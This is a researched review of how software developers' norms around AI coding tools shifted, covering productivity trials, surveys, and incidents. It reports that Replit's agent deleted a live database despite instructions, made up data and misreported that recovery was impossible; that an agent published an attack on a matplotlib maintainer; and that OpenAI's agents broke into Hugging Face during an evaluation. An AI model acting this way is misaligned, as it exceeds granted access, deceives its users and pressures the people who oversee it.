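Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust if somebody else exposes their AI use than if they admit it. If exposure loses them twice as much trust as admission, hiding AI use is the better choice on average only when the chance of exposure is below one half. In open-source projects the chance is probably much lower than that, because software can't reliably recognize AI-written commits. For the same reason, these projects could not easily follow Schilke and Reimann's suggestion of using AI detectors to enforce a disclosure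 rule strictly.

Gai opposes compulsory disclosure. In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, she warns that people may lie about their AI use, and that groups who already face doubts about their competence, such as women in engineering, may avoid AI. Torvalds had a similar worry about the Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag. Gai suggests either removing the label or making it something people want. Microsoft engineers rated their comfort with others knowing they used AI to write code at 6.17 out of 7, so the company may be partway to the second. But they were answering their employer, which had been encouraging them to use AI.

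Colleagues' enthusiasm for AI can also make people reluctant to talk about their own experience with it. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes a lecturer who was unwilling to tell colleagues about a failed attempt to use AI and described them as "in love with AI". Molly Sands, who leads the Atlassian team that ran the email experiment, says that in the technology industry, people who don't use AI at all are the ones who have to explain themselves. Microsoft's reviewers did not rate authors lower for writing a change without AI, but they might take a different view of a colleague who never used it.

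## Measurements of productivity

Engineers who have to explain why they don't use AI face a widespread belief that it makes programmers faster. Researchers have tested this belief in trials that randomly assign programmers or tasks to a group with AI or a group without it. Programmers got more done with AI in trials of the early autocomplete tools, but experienced programmers in a 2025 trial took longer with it. A follow-up trial with newer tools gave unreliable results because so many programmers avoided working without AI.

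Some researchers measure the time per task and others measure the number of tasks finished, so their percentages can't be compared directly. A programmer who needs 50% less time per task can finish 100% more tasks in the same amount of time.

### Trials of GitHub Copilot, 2022 and 2023

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and randomly chose 45 to use Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that returned the right response to a request but did not use a real network. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Among those who finished, the Copilot group averaged 71 minutes and the others 161, a 56% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

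This result is good evidence about one small task but weak evidence about ordinary work. The task needed no knowledge of existing code, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The researchers counted a program as finished once it passed 12 tests, and did not otherwise check its quality. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or Microsoft. Even so, the figure, usually rounded to 55%, became the most repeated productivity number in the literature reviewed in *Vibe Coding: Practice, Performance, Productivity, and Risk* (2026).

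Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three larger trials in real workplaces. The companies had given Copilot to randomly chosen developers to help decide how widely to adopt it. The researchers counted pull requests per week and estimated the effect on developers who took up the offer:

| Company | Developers | Trial period | Change in pull requests | Standard error |
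| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 320 | July to Dec 2023 | +18% | 19 points |
| An electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Sept to Oct 2023 | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined | | | +26% | 10 points |

The combined estimate of a 26% increase in finished tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft's result is statistically significant on its own. The increase corresponds to about 21% less time per task, much less than the 56% reduction in the freelancers' trial. Accenture abandoned a second trial after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Including that trial, with some guesses about who used Copilot, lowers the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

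The estimates are imprecise partly because many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the company sent two reminders in February 2023 that raised this to 42.5%. By April, developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early.

The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the success rate of builds, which turn source code into a program that can run, fell by 17%. Developers there may have been accepting suggestions and running builds to test them. Less experienced developers seemed to gain most from Copilot, in these trials and in the one with freelancers.

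### Experienced developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, ran the trial and paid the developers $150 an hour. The developers supplied 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Because the tasks were fixed before this assignment, nobody could appear more productive by splitting one change into three pull requests. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

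Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI lost time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output, although they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, probably because they needed less help and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues therefore said that AI might still save time in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

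Measuring output in lines of code would have led to the opposite conclusion, that AI made the developers more productive. With AI, they wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected task time, but they also took 19% longer to complete the same tasks. That is still about 24% more lines per hour worked.

Before the trial, 93% of participants had used language models and 44% had used Cursor, and those with Cursor experience slowed down by a similar amount. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) nevertheless says the researchers cautioned that the tools were brand new to participants. The small sample is a better reason for caution. The models are also several generations old now, and the trial ended before most developers used agents.

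### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025, covering more than 800 tasks, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned against relying on them. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out no effect.

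The main problem was that developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer quoted by METR avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Random assignment could not correct for this because it applied only to the tasks that developers submitted.

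To see how much this can matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight are ordinary and take 5 hours each by hand or 4.5 with AI. The other two suit AI unusually well and take 20 hours each by hand but 2 with AI.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight ordinary tasks | 40 | 36 | 10% |
| Two that suit AI | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| All ten | 80 | 40 | 50% |

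If the developer in this example holds back the two tasks that suit AI, even a perfectly run trial will show a time saving of only 10%, although AI halves her working time. METR's 2025 method, which averages the effect per task rather than adding up hours, would put the full saving at about 42%, but the trial would still show 10%. The true effect in METR's trial may be closer to its estimate than in this example, since only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been missing.

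Other problems added to the uncertainty. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of the developers who declined. Some participants left tasks unfinished after learning that they could not use AI for them, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Participants who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

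METR thinks developers were probably saving more time by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its later trial very weak evidence of how much. The trial is better evidence of what developers wanted, since some turned down paid work on their own projects rather than do half of it without AI. Microsoft had seen a milder form of this reluctance in 2023, when developers without Copilot asked for it. But wanting a tool does not show that it saves time, since many developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor afterwards, although AI had slowed the group down.

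### Other measurements from 2026

Researchers have since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, when many were starting to use Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI. It used the records of engineers who had adopted neither agent to predict how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

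The engineers chose whether to adopt an agent, so the adopters might have produced more anyway. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the adopters had started in October 2025, and found no effect. The gain lasted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In an earlier study of open-source projects, He and colleagues found that gains from Cursor disappeared by the third month.

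Murphy-Hill's 24% and Cui's 26% come from different comparisons. Cui compared Copilot users in 2022 and 2023 with colleagues who had no such tool. By 2026 Microsoft's engineers had had Copilot in their editors for years, so Murphy-Hill's 24% is the additional gain from agents. It measures the increase in merged pull requests, which can rise when people split their work into smaller pieces. Murphy-Hill's team works for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and found a gain about twice as large for users of Copilot CLI, a Microsoft product, as for users of Claude Code. The team could not explain the gap.

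In another study, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. METR compared these estimates with the time the staff actually spent and estimated that they worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as rough upper limits. Epoch AI, a research group that has made similar estimates, explains that such figures can be too high because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently, rather than doing all the same work by hand.

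Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this figure that coding agents had at least doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic, though some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. The extra code in METR's 2025 trial is a reason to doubt this assumption.

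METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned participants one of two models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All of them had to make the same program for training models run faster, so they could not hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. But the pilot compared only the two models and did not measure the benefit of using AI at all. Like the freelancers' trial, it was also limited to a single task.

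### Whether the extra code is good enough

A developer can merge more pull requests while reviewers spend more time checking them. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' solutions that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks. In the 2022 trial, the freelancers' programs only had to pass tests, so the trial could have missed similar faults.

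Company data suggest that teams are struggling to test and review code as fast as it is written. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, analysed 28 million runs. According to O'Reilly, a technical publisher, the total number of runs had risen by 59%, but the median team made 7% fewer runs on its main branch, the shared version of the code. The build success rate was 70.8%, the lowest in five years. A few teams that use agents heavily could have raised the total while the median team slowed down. The figures don't separate code written with AI from other code.

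In 2024, Google's DORA programme linked AI adoption with slower and less stable software delivery. More recently, it has linked AI with faster delivery, but still with more instability, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. These are correlations from surveys, so they can't show that AI caused the changes in speed or stability. One possible explanation is that teams have learned to produce more code with AI but not yet to catch all of its mistakes.

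Some of the extra work may fall on senior staff. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ. Most of the productivity studies would miss this work because they measure only the person who writes the code.

### How fast AI feels

Programmers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, sometimes guessing too low and sometimes too high. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial guessed that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time, but it had slowed them down. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI can exceed expectations on small, well-defined tasks and fall short of them on complicated real ones.

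Using the tool did not change people's estimates much in either trial. The freelancers without Copilot, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, also guessed 35% on average. METR's developers lowered their estimate only from 24% to 20% after months of work. They could tell fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they were not bad at judging time in general. But they had no comparison, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could make it feel faster.

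METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Both can be true if people use AI for jobs that would otherwise not have been worth doing. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken her a week by hand, even though her project barely needed it.

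Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

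Developers' estimates of the time AI saves them changed sharply between Atlassian's annual surveys. *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that 38% of developers said AI saved them any time in 2024, and 99% said so in 2025. The 2025 survey covered 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* reports that 68% of developers said they saved more than ten hours a week. Even at ten hours each, their savings alone would average almost seven hours across all developers, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. In 2026, only 26% said they saved ten hours or more.

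AI tools improved a great deal in that year, so they are unlikely to have become so much less useful. Developers may have started comparing new tools with the previous year's instead of with working by hand. They may also have spent more of the time they saved checking AI output, and only 28% said they faced noticeably less friction than before AI. A different mix of respondents could also explain part of the fall. METR's survey showed the opposite trend. Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, although they gave the earlier figure from memory.

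The fall in Atlassian's figures is therefore better evidence that people can't reliably estimate the hours AI saves them than that it now saves them less time. *Speeding up coding alone won't translate into business outcomes* (Harris, 2026) reports that developers in the 2026 survey were increasingly frustrated with AI tools. Atlassian concludes that faster coding leaves bottlenecks elsewhere, such as in planning and review. That may well be right, but Atlassian has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells software for planning and review.

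### When the results came out

Programmers and employers changed their behaviour before most of these results appeared, as the dates show:

| Study | Data collected | Published | What happened in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | May to June 2022 | February 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT; Stack Overflow bans its answers |
| Cui and colleagues | Sept 2022 to Dec 2023 | June 2025 | Gentoo bans AI contributions; Shopify requires staff to use AI |
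| METR's first trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | Microsoft managers hear that AI is "no longer optional" |
| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | February 2026 | Meta adds AI to performance reviews; kernel maintainers agree on disclosure |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | January to April 2026 | July 2026 | Amazon closes its leaderboard |

The first version of Cui's results may have circulated earlier, since the trials' public registry entry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from October 2024. But by then most developers in Stack Overflow's survey already used AI.

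Company policies sometimes went against the latest findings. Samsung and Apple restricted AI tools a few months after Peng reported a large productivity gain, because they were worried about their data. After METR reported a 19% slowdown in July 2025, Coinbase kept its target for AI-written code and Meta announced that it would assess staff on their use of AI. Meta dropped token counts from its reviews in September 2026, two months after Murphy-Hill and colleagues reported a lasting gain from agents.

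Employers may have known more than had been published at the time. Microsoft had the data from its own Copilot trial in April 2023, two years before the paper came out in June 2025, and it immediately gave the comparison group access to Copilot. Other companies could track their own pull requests and costs. Programmers could draw on their own experience, however unreliable, and see what their colleagues were doing.

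In the Microsoft data from 2026, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI in a given week were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it than if nobody had. The odds were also 82% higher if her direct manager used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether engineers were copying one another, following a manager's wishes or simply doing similar work that suited the tool. If the tool suited their work, a team could have adopted it because of the productivity gains long before anyone published a measurement of them.

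## Incidents and the rules that followed them

Programmers and employers rarely waited for productivity trials before changing their rules, and some reacted within days when something went wrong. After the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026, the people in charge added review, restricted what agents could access, or limited how much work strangers could send them, but they seldom banned AI.

### False security reports at curl

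curl is a tool and software library for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws in it, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, as its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

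Language models made it easy to apply for curl's bug bounty without finding a bug. In May 2025 someone reported an attack on curl through the web protocol HTTP/3, with a demonstration and debugger output. The function in the report did not exist in curl and the debugger output was fake, according to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), which covers a talk by Stenberg. By early July, about 20% of that year's reports were obvious AI slop, and only about 5% had described real vulnerabilities. Most of the rest had no clear signs of AI, though Stenberg often suspected it.

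Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team spent 30 to 240 hours per vulnerability. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, so one false report could use up a volunteer's whole week.

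Stenberg tried milder rules first. He required everyone who reported a flaw to state whether they had used AI, and he banned people who sent slop, according to an announcement quoted by OSnews. Reporters admitted to using AI in three or four cases, then stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough.

The failure of curl's declaration suggests that Thomas Gleixner's "Not-assisted-by" tag might not work either. Like the tag, curl's form required an answer from everyone, and people apparently lied. But many of them were strangers using pseudonyms and hoping for money, so they had less to lose than a kernel developer with a reputation.

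curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, about six months after Stenberg first suggested it in public. It also moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

### Better reports, more work

The reports improved almost as soon as curl returned to HackerOne. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, and many others described ordinary bugs.

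Ending the payments probably explains only part of this. On 4 February, Stenberg saw little sign that it had made a difference. When he asked other maintainers on social media, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend. etn.se's *New problem* adds the text editor Vim and the JavaScript system Node.js. Better AI tools are a more likely cause of a change across so many projects than curl's decision. Money was not the only thing attracting slop. At Stenberg's talk, a member of a project that had never paid for reports said the number it received had increased by 600%.

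The reports improved, but handling them did not take less work. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). On 14 May, the project received 18 within 24 hours, as many as it had once received in two months (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*).

At two reports a week, with 5% genuine, the team would have had about five vulnerabilities a year to fix. At one a day, with 15% genuine, it would have about 55, close to Stenberg's April estimate of nearly 50 for 2026. A genuine report also takes more work than a false one, because the team has to write a patch, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg had already been working 50 hours a week, and his wife now raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

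In June Stenberg announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) invited other projects to do the same, and several did. Afterwards he said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Nobody bought a support contract to get around it. He did not know whether attackers had taken advantage of the break, but he would have been surprised if they had.

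On 15 September, six weeks after the pause ended, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Tong had found it with Anthropic's OSS Scanner, and Stenberg presumes this tool uses the company's AI models. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

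Such serious flaws are rare, and curl's next rule reserved the private reporting channel for them. Since 26 October 2026, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess and fix these flaws. The drawback is that attackers learn about them slightly earlier.

The team soon tested this arrangement on 45 suspected vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner sent in one batch on 5 November. It confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, too trivial to count as vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its threshold. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because the suggested fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the reports continued like this.

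Stenberg's opinion of AI-found bugs had changed well before then. When he introduced the declaration, he said he had never seen a valid security report made with AI's help. In October 2025 his team finished checking 809 possible problems found by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and about 15% of them, or roughly 120, were real, according to *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. By autumn 2026, every vulnerability report curl received involved AI to some extent, and Stenberg no longer cared how people found flaws. He now asks for a short introduction written by a human, a program that reproduces the fault and, if possible, a patch.

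Some opponents of AI tell him to ignore such reports. He replies that a vulnerability found by AI is just as dangerous to users as any other. This makes a ban on AI much more harmful for security reports than for code. Gentoo loses only the patch when it rejects one written by AI, but if curl rejected an accurate report, the flaw would remain and attackers could find it with the same tools.

### Replit's deleted database

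Replit's customers build and run software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, had been building an application for nine days when the agent deleted the application's live database, which held contact details for business executives. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. The agent also made up data to cover the error, according to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025).

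Accounts agree that the agent deleted the database but differ on how much harm it did. Lemkin got the data back (Fortune, 2025), although the OECD's entry describes the loss as permanent. The agent had told him that it could not restore the database, but he found that the restore function worked. A news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, says that this was not a catastrophic software failure and that users may overestimate what such agents can do.

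Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "unacceptable" and said the company had started to separate development databases, which programmers use for experiments, from production databases, which hold real data. Replit was also working on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything, and Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

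Separating the two databases is an old precaution. Lemkin recalled, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the first rule he learned from his chief technology officer was never to touch the production database. Junior programmers can learn this rule from colleagues, and at many companies they have no access to that database anyway. Lemkin had tried to restrain the agent with an instruction, which it could fail to follow, whereas an agent without access to the production database can't delete it.

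### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what part AI played in several Amazon outages. In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost access for 13 hours to a tool that shows their spending. The newspaper's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the interruption followed changes engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make. Amazon says the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. It blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), which it argues could have happened with any tool. It told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

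These two accounts are compatible, because an agent can do damage only where somebody has given it access. Whichever account one stresses, Amazon's remedy was "mandatory peer review for production access", which requires a colleague to approve access to live systems. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for agents.

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that a document prepared for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written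 code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page.

Whether Amazon introduced a new sign-off rule is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes, citing a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that there was no such requirement. But according to documents seen by CNBC, Treadwell had also written that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

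Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, according to an NDTV report based on internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before releasing it. As reported, the rule applied whether or not AI was involved, so it does not contradict Amazon's denial. Amazon almost certainly added review after the outages, but it is uncertain whether it ever singled out AI-assisted work. Because Amazon sells Kiro, it had a reason not to say so if it did.

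### An agent's attack on a maintainer

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, recognized it as AI-generated and closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post complained that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" and called this gatekeeping.

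The agent seems to have run on OpenClaw, software for operating AI agents, but it is unclear how far it acted on its own. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" agent and points out that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had many posts clearly written by people. An agent's owner can tell it to write an angry post, or write one themselves and publish it under the agent's name.

matplotlib did not need a new rule to refuse this pull request. The change addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue", which only humans were allowed to work on, according to PC Gamer. LLVM has the same restriction. Shambaugh was enforcing an existing rule, and the attack followed from that.

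The case is more useful as evidence about penalties. Gossip and blacklisting hurt people, who have reputations to protect, but have little effect on an agent's account, which its owner can abandon and replace. Here the account publicly criticized the person enforcing the rule, and a maintainer who expects such a post may be slower to close the next pull request.

In its coverage of the dispute, Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never written, then withdrew the article and admitted that they came from an AI tool. Shambaugh recounts this in a follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

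### GitHub's limits on contributions

On 13 February 2026, a day after Willison wrote about the matplotlib dispute, GitHub (2026) let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. The timing is almost certainly a coincidence, because the feature would have taken more than a day to build. heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* connects GitHub's measures with the end of curl's payments and with Ghostty, which had begun accepting pull requests only by invitation.

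Turning off pull requests also keeps out good contributors, so GitHub added a milder option on 17 June. Maintainers can limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, and exempt people they trust (GitHub, 2026). Pull requests opened by an outsider's agents count towards the limit, but drafts do not. By the end of June, projects could also stop outsiders from opening issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2026).

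A few written policies already set such limits, but maintainers had to notice and close the extra pull requests themselves. GitHub's software now does this automatically, without having to detect AI. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, which makes AI agents, said the limit "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, said that enthusiastic users had long sent batches of nearly identical pull requests and that AI had accelerated this. Even OpenClaw's maintainers had needed to build their own bots against spam. GitHub chose these comments for its announcement, so they don't show how often the limits disappoint people.

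The limits apply to each project separately, so someone can stay below them while sending pull requests to hundreds of projects. GitHub says it is exploring ways to catch this.

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. These totals are a poor measure of maintainers' workload because they leave out the slop that maintainers closed without merging. They probably also include many changes that nobody else reviewed, since programmers can merge their own pull requests in their own projects. curl's figures are narrower but measure the burden better, because they include every report and an estimate of the time each one took.

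GitHub has mixed interests here. Its parent company, Microsoft, promotes AI heavily, as heise online points out, and GitHub sells tools that make pull requests easy to produce. Ashley Wolf, GitHub's head of open-source programmes, argued that low-quality contributions were nothing new.

### Why these incidents rarely led to bans

The earlier incidents led to bans. Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers within days of ChatGPT's release in 2022, and Samsung banned outside AI tools after its 2023 leak. Few people depended on the tools then, so the bans caused little disruption. By 2025, Replit's whole business was its agent and Amazon was pressing its developers to use AI, so neither company could easily have given up the tools because of one failure.

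Companies and volunteer projects also responded differently. Amazon could require two reviews for each change because it pays its reviewers. The curl team was already short of reviewers, so requiring more review would have made the shortage worse. Projects in this position reduced submissions or asked submitters to do more of the work. Open-source bans on AI-written code cut submissions more drastically, but maintainers have not usually cited a single spectacular failure to justify them.

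The newer rules are also easier to apply than bans because people don't need to know whether AI was involved. Whether Amazon requires two reviews depends on the system, GitHub limits the number of pull requests, and curl's public reporting depends on the severity of the flaw. Replit's separation of databases would also protect customers from a careless human.

A more alarming incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. It is unclear whether ordinary engineering teams changed their rules in response. At least one prominent change that autumn had a different cause. Stenberg said curl adopted its new procedure solely because reports were pouring in. Most programmers don't run cybersecurity evaluations, so they may have seen the break-in as a problem for AI companies. A team that did take it as a warning would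 probably review what its own agents can access, but few companies publish their access rules.

### Uneventful use leaves no record

All these cases are a biased sample because people report failures more than uneventful work. The OECD's collection of AI incidents includes the database that Replit's agent deleted, but it doesn't cover the times agents left databases intact. Without a count of both, nobody can work out how often such failures happen, or whether careful humans would have caused fewer.

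The widespread use of AI adds to the problem. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a week and 930 of them involve an agent, a share similar to the 93% that Meta reported. If one change in a hundred causes a fault whether or not AI was involved, about nine of the ten faults each week will involve an agent. A list of those faults would make agents look dangerous, even though they don't affect the fault rate in this example. For the same reason, an Amazon document linking AI-assisted changes to several outages would be of little use for judging the risk unless it also gave the share of all changes that were AI-assisted.

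Some failures go unreported too. Lemkin had a large audience and posted about his database while he was trying to recover it, but a company that loses data the same way may tell only the people affected. When an outage becomes public, the company may prefer to call it user error, while reporters have a better story if AI was to blame. Rule changes are reported just as unevenly. Replit announced its safeguards to reassure customers, but a team that gives its agents more access after a good year has no reason to announce it.

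curl's record is more reliable than the others because Stenberg counts the useful reports as well as the false ones. Even so, he complained in autumn 2026 that many people still believed AI was flooding curl with made-up reports, months after these had practically stopped.

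## Which pressures moved the norms

Incidents explain why some teams added reviews or limited submissions, but not why programmers adopted AI tools. Other possible causes are measured productivity gains, programmers' own sense that the tools were useful as they improved, pressure from managers, imitation, and reduced legal fears. Several of these coincided in 2025, when agents spread and employers began to issue mandates, so dates alone can't separate them. Evidence of who changed first, and whether people without managers changed too, could help.

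### How groups come to behave alike

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organizations in the same field resemble one another. Coercive pressure comes from whoever an organization depends on. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio and Powell recall the New York television station WNET, which relied on shrinking government funds and could not risk upsetting its critics in Washington. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works copy organizations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professional standards, which people learn in training and carry from one employer to the next.

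An AI mandate puts coercive pressure on employees. A chief executive who issues one because competitors have done so is imitating those competitors. A programmer who insists on reading the code an agent writes because she learned to in her first job is following a professional standard. People can yield to any of these pressures whether or not the tool works, so wide adoption is weak evidence that the tool works.

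Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes people whose choices depend on how many others have already made the same choice. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for her.

Suppose ten programmers are deciding whether to use a coding agent. One will use it whatever the others do, so her threshold is 0. Another needs to see one colleague use it first, another needs to see two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see nine. The first programmer starts, the second follows, and eventually all ten use the agent. Now suppose the second programmer needs to see two colleagues use it instead of one. The first programmer starts and nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of users has fallen from ten to one.

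A manager could spread the agent through the second team by ordering the cautious programmer to start using it, since the other eight would then follow. If he later withdrew the order, she would keep using the agent because her nine colleagues did. The change would have depended on both the order and the imitation that followed, so dividing the credit between them would make little sense. A better tool could have the same effect as the order by lowering her threshold. Real teams wouldn't follow this pattern so exactly, because programmers can't always see what their colleagues use.

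### What to look for

| Explanation | When norms should have changed | Who should have changed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured productivity | After favourable results | Employers with access to the results |
| Felt usefulness | As the tools improved | People whose work suits the tools, with or without a manager |
| Management pressure | Soon after an order | Employees under mandates |
| Imitation | Slowly, then quickly | People and projects with close ties to users |
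| Incidents | Soon after a failure | The teams affected |
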